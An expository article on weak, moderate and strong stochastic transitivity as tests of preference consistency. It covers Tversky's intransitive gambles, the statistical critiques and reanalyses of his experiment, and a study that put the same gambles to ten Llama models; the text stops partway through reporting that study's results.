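# Weak, Moderate and Strong Stochastic Transitivity as Tests of Language Model Preferences

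## What the three conditions say

Stochastic transitivity is a family of conditions on how often a chooser picks one option over another. It adapts an older requirement, transitivity, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Economists and psychologists developed the stochastic versions around 1960 for human subjects who did not always give the same answer twice. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models, which generate text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one.

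Researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents, help with peer review and answer ethical questions, and they commonly reduce the answers to one ranking or one score per option. This assumes that the preferences have a consistent order. If they are circular, no set of scores can reproduce them, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

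### From answers to choice probabilities

Ordinary transitivity applies to a fixed relation, in which the chooser either prefers A to B or does not, and chance plays no part. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, point out that this makes the axiom hard to apply to a language model, because the same model may answer the same question differently under a different random seed. Suppose a model picks A over B in seven runs out of ten. Neither a loose nor a strict definition of preference is much use here. If a single run is enough to establish a preference, the model prefers A to B and also B to A, and almost every chooser with a little randomness counts as intransitive. If all ten runs must agree, the model has no preference on this pair, so the pair can't be used to test the axiom.

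The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no relation with a choice probability. P(A,B) is the probability that the chooser picks A when offered A and B. Since the chooser has to pick one of the two, P(B,A) = 1 − P(A,B).

One way to estimate P(A,B) for a language model is to ask it many times and count how often it picks A. Song and colleagues put each pair of gambles to each model under ten random seeds and in both orders, which gives twenty answers per estimate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses four wordings of the question, both orders and randomly assigned labels for the options, and takes repeated samples under each of the eight combinations of wording and order. Among other things, these precautions guard against position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its position in the prompt. A model that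 always picks the first option has P(A,B) = 1 in one order and 0 in the other. Pooling the orders gives 1/2, which is a reasonable measure of how the model ranks A against B but doesn't distinguish a model with a strong position bias from one that is undecided in either order.

The alternative is to skip the sampling and read the probabilities directly from the model. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), the model has to reply "1" or "2". The experimenters take the probabilities it assigns to those two tokens at the start of its reply, rescale them to sum to 1, and average over both orders of the options. The result has no sampling error, but the method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which is one reason the study leaves out closed commercial systems. The method also only measures how the model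 replies without reasoning first, a limitation the same team acknowledged in 2025, when it restricted its models to one-token answers.

The number from either method depends on the wording of the question and the temperature as well as on the model. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the model picks a token. With two possible replies, a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 becomes about 0.99 at temperature 0.2 and about 0.60 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so its answers should be identical each time. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, checks this by giving each model the same comparison ten times.

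### Weak, moderate and strong

All three conditions apply to any three options labelled so that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2. They differ in how large P(A,C) must then be.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C).
- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

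Whoever satisfies the strong condition satisfies the moderate one, and whoever satisfies the moderate condition satisfies the weak one.

If a chooser has P(A,B) = 0.7 and P(B,C) = 0.8, the weak condition requires P(A,C) to be at least 0.5, the moderate condition at least 0.7, and the strong condition at least 0.8. A chooser with P(A,C) = 0.75 therefore passes the weak and moderate conditions but fails the strong one. Real choosers often show this pattern. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, reproduces data on female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls. The frogs chose call B over call A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. Because 69% is above 63% but below 84%, the frogs are moderately but not strongly transitive.

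The weak condition concerns only majorities. If we rank A at least as high as B whenever P(A,B) is at least 1/2, the weak condition holds exactly when these pairwise rankings fit together into a single ranking, possibly with ties, as Toyoda (2026) notes in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. In the example above, a value of exactly 0.5 for P(A,C) would fail, because the condition has to hold under every labelling of the three options. P(C,A) would be 0.5 and P(A,B) is 0.7, so P(C,B) would have to be at least 0.5, but it is 0.2. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both above 0.5, then P(A,C) must be above 0.5 as well.

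The weak condition depends only on majorities, so a chooser who picks A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time passes even if they pick A over C only 51% of the time. The moderate condition excludes this pattern. It applies the weak condition at every threshold from 1/2 upwards, so if P(A,B) and P(B,C) both reach a given threshold, P(A,C) must reach it too. In their 2026 paper, Song and colleagues define "medium-certain" and "high-certain" transitivity by this formula at the thresholds 0.75 and 0.9. These names are easy to confuse with the moderate and strong conditions, but both properties follow from the moderate condition and neither is equivalent to it.

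He and Natenzon's version of the moderate condition requires P(A,C) to be strictly greater than the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal. In the worked example, a value of exactly 0.7 therefore fails their condition but passes the classical one. They add that no one could distinguish the two versions with a finite amount of data, so the difference matters for proofs but not for experiments.

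If the majority order is A, B, C and no two of the probabilities P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C) are equal, there are six ways to rank the probabilities by size. The weak condition allows all six. The moderate condition excludes the two in which P(A,C) is the smallest, and the strong condition allows only the two in which it is the largest. The share of weakly transitive arrangements that the moderate condition allows falls quickly as options are added. He and Natenzon count two thirds for three options, less than a quarter for four, and less than one in seventeen for five.

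All three conditions compare probabilities only with one another and with 1/2. Changing the temperature moves two-token probabilities towards or away from 1/2 but preserves their ranking. So if the probabilities come from a single presentation order, a chooser that passes any of the conditions at one nonzero temperature passes it at every other. If the probabilities are averaged over both orders, this is guaranteed only for the weak condition. The averages stay on the same side of 1/2, but their relative sizes can change, which can change the results for the moderate and strong conditions.

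### Single-score models and the Bradley–Terry model

The strong condition is worth taking seriously because the most common models of noisy choice all satisfy it.

Those models give each option one fixed score, s. At every choice the chooser adds a fresh random error, e, to each of the two scores, with the errors independent and from the same distribution, and picks the option with the higher total. Then

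P(A,B) = Pr(s_A + e_A > s_B + e_B) = Pr(e_B − e_A < s_A − s_B) = F(s_A − s_B),

where F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between two errors. F never decreases, and F(0) = 1/2 because the two errors are interchangeable (leaving exact ties aside). If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2, the score gaps from A to B and from B to C are both zero or positive. The gap from A to C is the sum of the two, so it is at least as large as either of them, and P(A,C) is therefore at least as large as P(A,B) and P(B,C). That is the strong condition.

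The argument does not depend on the shape of the noise. If the errors are normally distributed, the model is Thurstone's, from 1927. If F is the logistic function, it is the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers use to turn human comparisons into training signals for language models and to rank models from pairwise verdicts. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so P(A,B) and P(B,C) determine P(A,C). In the worked example, the odds are 7 to 3 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C, so the odds for A over C are 28 to 3, a probability of about 0.90.

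The strong condition can fail if the errors are not independent or do not have the same distribution for every option, because some pairs can then be harder to compare than others with the same score difference. He and Natenzon prove that the moderate condition is exactly what still holds if the difficulty of comparing two options behaves like a distance between them.

A violation of the strong condition therefore rules out every model with one score per option and independent, identically distributed noise. Chawla and colleagues base their test of language models on this fact. They call these models "random utility models", but He and Natenzon use that term for a different class, in which the chooser draws an entire ranking at random. Models in that class can violate even the weak condition.

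The converse does not hold. Passing the strong condition does not show that a chooser follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the worked example is enough to see it: P(A,C) = 0.8 satisfies the strong condition, while Bradley–Terry permits only 0.90. One might hope that some other noise distribution would always fit. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give a four-option example that defeats this hope too. A buyer compares cars with fuel economies of 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, where car 1 is also the most comfortable and car 4 the least. If two cars differ by at least 10 kilometres per litre, the buyer always takes the more economical one. Otherwise comfort decides, with some noise. This can give

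P(1,2) = 6/8, P(3,4) = 5/8, P(1,3) = 7/8, P(2,4) = 1.

The buyer also always takes car 1 over car 4, and any value from 1/2 to 7/8 for P(2,3) satisfies the strong condition. But no model that gives each car a single score and bases the probabilities on score differences can fit these choices, whatever the scores or noise. Since P(1,2) exceeds P(3,4), the gap between cars 1 and 2 would have to be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Rearranging this inequality shows that the gap between 1 and 3 would also be larger than the gap between 2 and 4. P(1,3) would then have to be at least P(2,4), but it is smaller.

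The strong condition corresponds instead to a looser kind of score, in which P(A,B) rises with A's score and falls with B's but need not depend on the difference between them. He and Natenzon credit this equivalence, for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, to Tversky and Russo in 1969. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, uses it to make the practical point that a chooser of this kind varies more on one pair than on another only because of where the options sit on the scale. For Bradley–Terry itself the exact test is Luce's product rule from 1959:

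P(A,B) × P(B,C) × P(C,A) = P(A,C) × P(C,B) × P(B,A).

If the chooser answers each pair once, the left side is the chance that the choices form a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the chance that they form a cycle in the other. These chances are always equal under the Bradley–Terry model.

### A mixture of rankings

So far the chooser has had one order in mind and some noise around it. A chooser might instead have several complete, consistent rankings, draw one at random for each choice, and follow it without error. This is the mixture of rankings, which some papers call the random preference model or the linear ordering polytope. The title of a study that used it with brain-damaged patients sums up the idea: *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*.

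In Si's example from a snack experiment, pooled across participants, KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat fruit snacks 61% of the time. These figures violate the strong condition because 61% is less than 84%. Yet a mix of four rankings reproduces them without any noise: 58% of the weight on KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 23% on fruit, KitKat, M&M's; 16% on fruit, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% on KitKat, fruit, M&M's. Si assumes that different people hold these rankings, but the arithmetic is the same if one chooser switches between them.

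A mixture of rankings has to satisfy an inequality of its own. Consider the statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A". No single ranking makes all three true, so each ranking makes at most two of them true, and averaging over rankings cannot change that. Hence P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) is at most 2. Substituting 1 − P(A,C) for P(C,A) gives

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

With up to five options, a set of choice probabilities could have come from some mixture of rankings exactly when it satisfies this inequality for every three options, along with the trivial requirements that no probability is negative and that P(A,B) and P(B,A) sum to 1. With six or more options, further inequalities must also hold.

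Neither the mixture nor the weak condition implies the other, as Song and colleagues stress. Suppose a chooser puts a third of the weight on each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. A ranks above B in two of the three, B above C in two, and C above A in two, so P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) are all 2/3 and the majorities form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, applied to a single chooser. The weak condition fails, although every choice came from a consistent ranking. The inequality still holds, but only just, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

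In another of Si's examples, P(A,B) = 0.9, P(B,C) = 0.9 and P(A,C) = 0.6. The majorities form the ranking ABC, so the weak condition holds. But if 90% of the draws put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% must do both and so put A above C. No mixture of rankings can therefore give P(A,C) = 0.6. The inequality fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is above the limit of 1.

The lowest value of P(A,C) that each requirement permits shows how the two come apart. For Bradley–Terry the entry is the only value permitted.

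| Requirement | P(A,B) = P(B,C) = 0.6 | P(A,B) = 0.7, P(B,C) = 0.8 | P(A,B) = P(B,C) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture of rankings | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Almost any third probability satisfies the mixture inequality when a chooser is close to indifferent, but when the chooser's preferences are firm, the inequality is much stricter than the weak condition. In *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) treat the two conditions as different formal accounts of where variability comes from. They apply both when they reclassify the participants in the brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues, which they criticise.

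The moderate condition settles the matter for three options, since it implies the inequality. Label the options so that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2. The moderate condition makes P(A,C) at least the smaller of them, so

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ P(A,B) + P(B,C) − min{P(A,B), P(B,C)} = max{P(A,B), P(B,C)} ≤ 1.

The inequality for the opposite direction around the circle reduces to P(A,C) ≤ P(A,B) + P(B,C), which holds because the right side is at least 1. So with up to five options, a mixture of rankings can always produce a moderately transitive chooser's choice probabilities.

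This no longer holds with six options. He and Natenzon adapt an example from 1983 in which the chooser is moderately transitive, always picks 1 over 3 and 6, 2 over 3 and 5, and 4 over 5 and 6, and is fairly close to indifferent on the remaining pairs. Any ranking the chooser uses must respect the certain choices. If a ranking puts 3 above 4, it also puts 2 above 6 and 1 above 5, because 1 and 2 are above 3 while 5 and 6 are below 4. A ranking also cannot put both 6 above 2 and 5 above 1, because 1 is above 6 and 2 is above 5, which would create a cycle. So at most one of "3 above 4", "6 above 2" and "5 above 1" can hold in any ranking, and in a mixture of rankings their probabilities can sum to at most 1. In one version of the example, the probabilities are 0.52, 0.44 and 0.44, which sum to 1.40.

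### Cycles in single answers and cycles in majorities

A preference cycle occurs when A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Many studies of language models count cycles instead of testing any of the conditions above. The meaning of the count depends on whether the cycles are in single answers or in majority choices, because only a majority cycle violates the weak condition. An experimenter who asks about each pair once can find cycles only in single answers. Finding a majority cycle requires enough answers on every pair to tell which option is chosen more than half the time.

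Cycles in single answers turn up even in well-ordered choosers. If the three answers are independent, the probability of a cycle in one direction or the other is

P(A,B) × P(B,C) × P(C,A) + P(A,C) × P(C,B) × P(B,A).

Someone who flips a fair coin for each pair of three options produces a cycle 25% of the time. A chooser with P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C) all at 0.9 is perfectly ordered and satisfies the strong condition, yet it still produces a cycle 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09). If all three probabilities rise to 0.99, the rate falls to about 1%. The order is the same in both cases, but the second chooser is more decisive, meaning that its choice probabilities lie further from 1/2. A low rate of cycles in single answers may therefore only mean that a model gives the same answer nearly every time, and a lower rate in one model than in another is not by itself a sign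 of better-ordered preferences.

The formula also fails to flag some disordered choosers. When P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) are all 0.51, the majority preferences form a cycle, but single answers to the three questions form one 25.03% of the time, which in practice is indistinguishable from the 25% that coin flips would produce. The Condorcet chooser, which draws a new ranking for each question, gives cyclic answers 33% of the time. If the same chooser drew one ranking and kept it for all three questions, its answers would never form a cycle.

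High cycle rates are more informative than low ones. Under the moderate condition, the chance of a cycle in single answers is at most m(1 − m), where m is the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C), so it never exceeds 25%. A mixture of rankings can reach one third. A chooser who satisfies only the weak condition can come close to one half if they always choose A over B and B over C but are nearly indifferent between A and C. If the answers are independent, an average rate reliably above 25% would therefore count against the moderate condition, even without estimates of the individual probabilities.

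Below that level, a raw percentage needs a baseline. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* labels cycles among three films as violations of the weak condition, but compares their share with the shares from two simulated choosers, using the same pairs and the same number of answers per pair. One chooser flips fair coins. The other follows the Bradley–Terry model with the scores that best fit the language model's own choices. The second baseline is more useful because it gives the rate to expect from a chooser that has a consistent order and only as much noise as the fitted scores imply. An excess over that rate is a reason to re-examine the majorities.

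## Tversky's gambles and the problem of testing transitivity from noisy choices

Psychologists and economists tested the weak condition on human preferences throughout the 1950s and found no significant violation. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) lists seven such experiments. Tversky wanted to know whether an experimenter could deliberately produce reliable cycles, not whether people are intransitive in general, so he built his options around a decision rule that generates cycles.

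### Five gambles and a rule that goes in circles

The rule is a lexicographic semiorder. Tversky illustrates it with an employer who cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer takes the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose A, B and C score 110, 112 and 114, and A has the most experience and C the least. The employer picks A over B and B over C on experience, but C over A on intelligence.

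Tversky translated this into five gambles, each with a single prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in prize much easier to judge than small differences in chance. Tversky expected some people to ignore the chances when comparing neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who chooses this way must violate transitivity somewhere in the sequence from a to e.

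Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, showing them each neighbouring pair and the pair a–e three times. He kept the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose from each of the ten pairs four times a session, so each student answered 20 times per pair. Unrelated gambles were mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember.

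Six of the eight participants produced majority cycles, all in the direction Tversky expected. Participant 1 chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, yet chose e over a in 85%. Another participant described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards, but when asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

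The effect depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, 6 when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he cut the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10.

### What went wrong with the test

Majorities from 20 answers can form a cycle by chance, so Tversky ran a likelihood-ratio test for each person. The test measures how much worse the data fit when the choice probabilities have to satisfy the weak condition. He replaced each proportion that violated the condition with 1/2 to find the best fit under it. For participant 1, these were the proportions for a over d (0.45), a over e (0.15) and b over e (0.40). They add about 0.2, 10.8 and 0.8 to the test statistic of 11.82, so nearly all the evidence comes from the pair a and e. Tversky compared the statistic with a chi-square distribution that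 had one degree of freedom for each replaced proportion, and rejected the weak condition at the 5% level for five of the eight participants.

Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, showed that the chi-square distribution is the wrong reference distribution for this test. It suits a hypothesis that fixes a probability at an exact value, whereas the weak condition only sets limits. If the only limit is that P(A,B) is at least 1/2, and the true value is exactly 1/2, then A is chosen more often than B in about half of all samples. Those samples satisfy the limit, so the statistic is zero. In the other half, the statistic behaves like a chi-square with one degree of freedom. The correct reference distribution is therefore an even mixture of zero and that chi-square. Statisticians call such mixtures chi-bar-square distributions. With several limits, the weights depend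 on the shape of the permitted region near the best-fitting point.

The region permitted by the weak condition has an awkward shape. Five gambles make ten pairs, and each pair's choice probability can be above or below 1/2, which divides the space of possibilities into 2^10 = 1,024 boxes. Each box determines which gamble in every pair is chosen more often. Only 120 boxes, one for each ranking of the five gambles, are free of cycles. The permitted region is those 120 boxes joined together, with corners and notches where they meet the other 904.

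Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, identify another fault in Tversky's analysis, which did not let each participant have a different preference order. A proper test has to use whichever of the 120 rankings fits the participant best. Tversky's largest statistic, 15.94 for participant 4, measures how poorly the order e, d, c, b, a fits that person's answers. Calculated from his published proportions, the statistic for the order c, d, e, b, a is only about 2.6, because that order contradicts just two narrow majorities (65% for b over c and 60% for e over c). The evidence against transitivity is stronger for participant 1, whose statistic is still about 9.3 under the best ranking.

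Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) report in *Transitivity of Preferences* that only one of Tversky's violations remains significant after Iverson and Falmagne's correction. They also found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over the preceding 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

Toyoda's likelihood-ratio test from September 2026 also uses a chi-bar-square distribution, but its null hypothesis is that the weak condition fails. In the older tests the null hypothesis is that the condition holds, so a participant with too little data to reject it passes. For every three options, Toyoda's test measures how far the observed proportions are from each of the two possible cycles. The choices count as ordered only if the smallest of these distances is large enough.

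Toyoda sets the cutoff using the disordered chooser most likely to pass as ordered, who always picks C over A but is indifferent between A and B and between B and C. In a quarter of large samples, the majority choices in both indifferent pairs happen to complete a cycle, and the statistic is zero. In half the samples, one of these majorities goes the other way, and the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In the remaining quarter both do, and the distribution has two degrees of freedom. The cutoff at the 5% level is about 4.23, and Toyoda proves that it is the same for any number of options. In simulations of this chooser with 100 to 900 answers per pair, the rate of false passes stayed close to 5%.

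Tversky's participant 8 shows how demanding this is. The majorities in this person's answers form a perfect ranking. But while c beat e in 80% of trials, e beat d and c beat d in only 60%, and moving the proportion for c over d to 1/2 is enough to break the weak condition. The distance is about 0.8, far below the cutoff, though a cutoff derived for large samples is only a rough guide with 20 answers. So there are too few answers to establish a cycle in most of these students, or an order even in the one who looked most orderly.

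### Orderly preferences that change

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that better statistics would not have been enough, because a violation of the weak condition does not show that preferences are intransitive. They imagine a thesis adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places but starts from a different classroom on each of three weekdays, so the adviser's choices reproduce the Condorcet cycle. They propose testing whether choices fit a mixture of rankings instead. For five gambles, this test applies the mixture inequality to every set of three gambles in both directions, which gives 20 inequalities, and again uses a chi-bar-square distribution.

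Six of Tversky's eight participants violate at least one inequality, but only participant 3 does so clearly (p = 0.01), with participant 6 borderline (p = 0.05). Participant 1 violates six of the 20 inequalities, all by small amounts (p = 0.34). Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles, so Regenwetter and colleagues think that one clear violation could be due to chance. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled answers across people. Twelve fell outside what a mixture of rankings can produce, four of them significantly, which is no more than expected from a 5% error rate.

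They then repeated the experiment on 18 students without screening. Each student answered every pair 20 times in each of three sets of gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars. The second had equal expected values, which were meant to make the trade-offs harder, and the third had prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Of the 54 data sets, 23 satisfied all the inequalities exactly. Only two violated them significantly, and both came from the same student.

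The replication also shows that a raw count of cycles is weak evidence against transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's first answers to all ten pairs, then the second answers, and so on, and counted the cycles within each group. The two data sets with significant violations had 29 and 46 cycles. Twelve of the other data sets had more than 29, and six of those fitted the mixture perfectly.

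*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), by the same three researchers, had already recommended abandoning the weak condition as a model of transitive individual preferences. The adviser example illustrates one reason, and another is that the weak condition in effect requires a complete ranking, while the original axiom also allows someone to be indifferent between some options or unable to compare them. For five options, there are over a thousand times as many transitive relations as strict rankings. If people are close to indifferent and the experimenter makes them choose anyway, small samples will often contain majority cycles by chance. The weak condition also ignores the size of a majority.

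Their own test avoids only some of these problems. It also assumes strict rankings, so a failure would not prove intransitivity either, as they acknowledge. A pass is also weaker evidence of transitivity than it seems. They estimate that the test detects 76.6% of violations, but this is an average over 1,000 points chosen at random from the space of possible probabilities. Someone who follows Tversky's rule with a lot of noise may be much harder to detect. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 had favoured Tversky's conclusions, but its candidate models did not include a mixture of rankings.

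### Errors and changes of mind behind the proportions

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputed this approach's assumption that a person draws a new preference independently for every choice. People may instead keep a preference for a while and then change it, or sometimes press the wrong button, and choice proportions omit the information needed to tell these cases apart.

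Two examples in Birnbaum (2021), *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, show that tests based on choice proportions can give the wrong answer about whether someone's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone always prefers X to Y to Z but answers wrongly 10% of the time on X–Y and Y–Z and 30% of the time on X–Z. Then P(X,Y) + P(Y,Z) − P(X,Z) = 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the mixture inequality's upper limit of 1 even though the preferences never changed. Now suppose someone spends a third of the time in the ranking X, Y, Z, a third in the cycle X over Y over Z over X, and a third in the reverse cycle. P(X,Y), P(Y,Z) and P(X,Z) are all 2/3, so this person satisfies the mixture inequality and the weak and strong conditions while holding cyclic preferences two thirds of the time.

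Birnbaum's remedy is to ask each question twice within a short session and treat a reversal as an error, assuming that true preferences change only between sessions. If each answer is wrong with probability e, the two answers disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). A person who reverses 18% of their answers therefore has an error rate of 10%.

Asking about each of three pairs twice in a session gives 64 possible answer patterns. The model predicts how often each pattern occurs from three error rates, one per pair, and the share of sessions a person spends in each of eight true states (six rankings and two cycles). The analyst fits the model twice, the second time with both cycles ruled out. If the second fit is significantly worse, the person probably held cyclic preferences at least part of the time.

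Birnbaum's experiment used gambles that Butler and Pogrebna had designed for people who choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. In one set, X has a two-thirds chance of paying £15 and otherwise pays £3, Y always pays £10, and Z has a one-third chance of paying £27 and otherwise pays £5. X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Each of 22 participants answered every question twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences in at least some sessions, and 14 showed evidence of changing their true preferences. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart, which should not happen if people draw a new preference for every choice.

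*Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) applied Birnbaum's methods to 136 people, in part with gambles closer to Tversky's. In these gambles, the chance of winning rose from 50% to 66% as the prize fell from $100 to $84. Very few people were systematically intransitive. The two camps disagree much more about method than about the result for this kind of gamble.

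### Using response times to separate noise from preference

Birnbaum's method assumes that errors are independent and that preferences don't change within a session. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) replaces these assumptions with the well-established finding that people answer faster when one option is clearly better.

The majority choice can be misleading if the noise is skewed. Suppose the advantage a person sees in A over C is 8 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. A is better by 2 on average, but the person chooses C two thirds of the time. This shows up in response times, because the person chooses A quickly and C slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore infer a preference for one option only if, within every time limit, the person chose it at least as many times as the other.

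The proof is short. Larger momentary advantages produce faster answers, so if one option is ahead at every time limit, then for any size k, an advantage greater than k is at least as likely for that option as for the other. Summing over all k shows that the option's average advantage is zero or positive. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the noise except that it averages to zero, and it also covers people who draw a new ranking for each choice. If every link in a cycle passes the test, transitive preferences plus noise of this kind cannot explain the cycle.

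They applied the method to two existing experiments with Tversky-like gambles. In the larger one, 60 people answered each of 20 pairs 12 times under each of four conditions. In the other, a brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people answered each pair 20 times. The method was often inconclusive. It settled every link in 21% of the possible loops of options in the larger study and 54% in the other. Of the settled loops, an average of 19% per person were true cycles in the larger study and 14% in the other. The method could attribute 19% of all violations of weak stochastic transitivity to cyclic preferences in the larger study and 40% in the other. The remaining violations may or may not be noise.

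These figures are the strongest evidence here that some human cycles are real, but they are still subject to the sampling error that undermined Tversky's test. The theorem concerns a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but the application estimates both from 12 or 20 answers per pair. When someone chose an option only once, it has a single response time to work from. Some of the cycles could therefore still be due to sampling error. In the typical cycle, a series of small trade-offs conflicts with a large one. In the example Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give, people repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, and then accept a much worse chance for a much larger prize. Tversky's rule predicts a cycle in the opposite direction.

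## The same gambles put to ten Llama models

In a 2025 paper, Song and colleagues put Tversky's gambles to ten language models and concluded that the models generally satisfied transitivity. Violations were rare, but a model that ignored the gambles would have produced just as few. Clintin Davis-Stober, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the reanalysis of Tversky's data by Regenwetter and colleagues.

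### Sixty thousand one-token answers

Six of the ten models are versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and four are versions of Llama 3, with 8 or 70 billion. Five are base models, which Meta trained only to continue text. The other five are "chat" or "instruct" versions of the same models, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

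The models chose between gambles within five sets of five. Three sets came from Tversky and two from a 2014 study of human choice by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. In one of the 2014 sets, the prizes are about five times Tversky's originals. In the other, the prizes drop much faster, from $31.99 to $16.19, so the expected value falls from $9.33 to $7.42 along the sequence instead of rising.

Each prompt described two gambles and ended with "I choose Gamble", which the model had to complete with "1" or "2". There were six wordings, with the chance of winning written as a fraction or a percentage and the prize written as a bare number, with the word "dollars", or with a dollar sign. With 20 ordered pairs per set and ten random seeds, this came to 60,000 answers.

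The models received exact probabilities instead of Tversky's discs. They could still have followed his rule, but they did not have the same reason to ignore small differences in probability.

### How the Bayes factor works

For each combination of model, gamble set and wording, Song and colleagues pooled the answers from the two orders, which gave 20 answers on each of ten pairs. They used Bayes factors to test each of these 300 data sets against the weak condition and against the mixture of rankings.

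A Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models predict the same data. Here the first model allows only choice probabilities that satisfy the condition, and the second allows any choice probabilities. A Bayes factor of 5 means that the observed answers are five times as probable under the first model as under the second.

The calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each set of choice probabilities is before any answers come in. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely and, as *Evaluating Manifest Monotonicity Using Bayes Factors* notes, favours no particular ordering. The answers turn the prior into a posterior. Then

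Bayes factor = (share of the posterior that satisfies the condition) / (share of the prior that satisfies it).

*Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* describes the practical procedure, which is to draw many values from the prior and the posterior and count how many of each meet the constraint.

For a single pair, half of a uniform prior satisfies the condition that P(A,B) is at least 1/2. If a model picks A in 14 of 20 answers, 96% of the posterior satisfies it, so the Bayes factor is 0.96/0.5, or about 1.9. If the model picks A only 6 times, the Bayes factor is about 0.08. The Bayes factor can't exceed 2, because the share of the posterior can't exceed 1, but it can get arbitrarily close to zero if the model picks B often enough.

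Song and colleagues took their cut-offs from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A Bayes factor above 3.16 (the square root of 10) is "substantial" evidence for the condition, and one below 0.316 is substantial evidence against it, which they count as a violation. Anything in between is inconclusive.

### Eleven violations

Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below 0.316. Ten were violations of the mixture and one was a violation of the weak condition. Llama 3 8B Instruct produced seven of the 11, including the violation of the weak condition. The other four came from other chat or instruct models, and none came from the base models.

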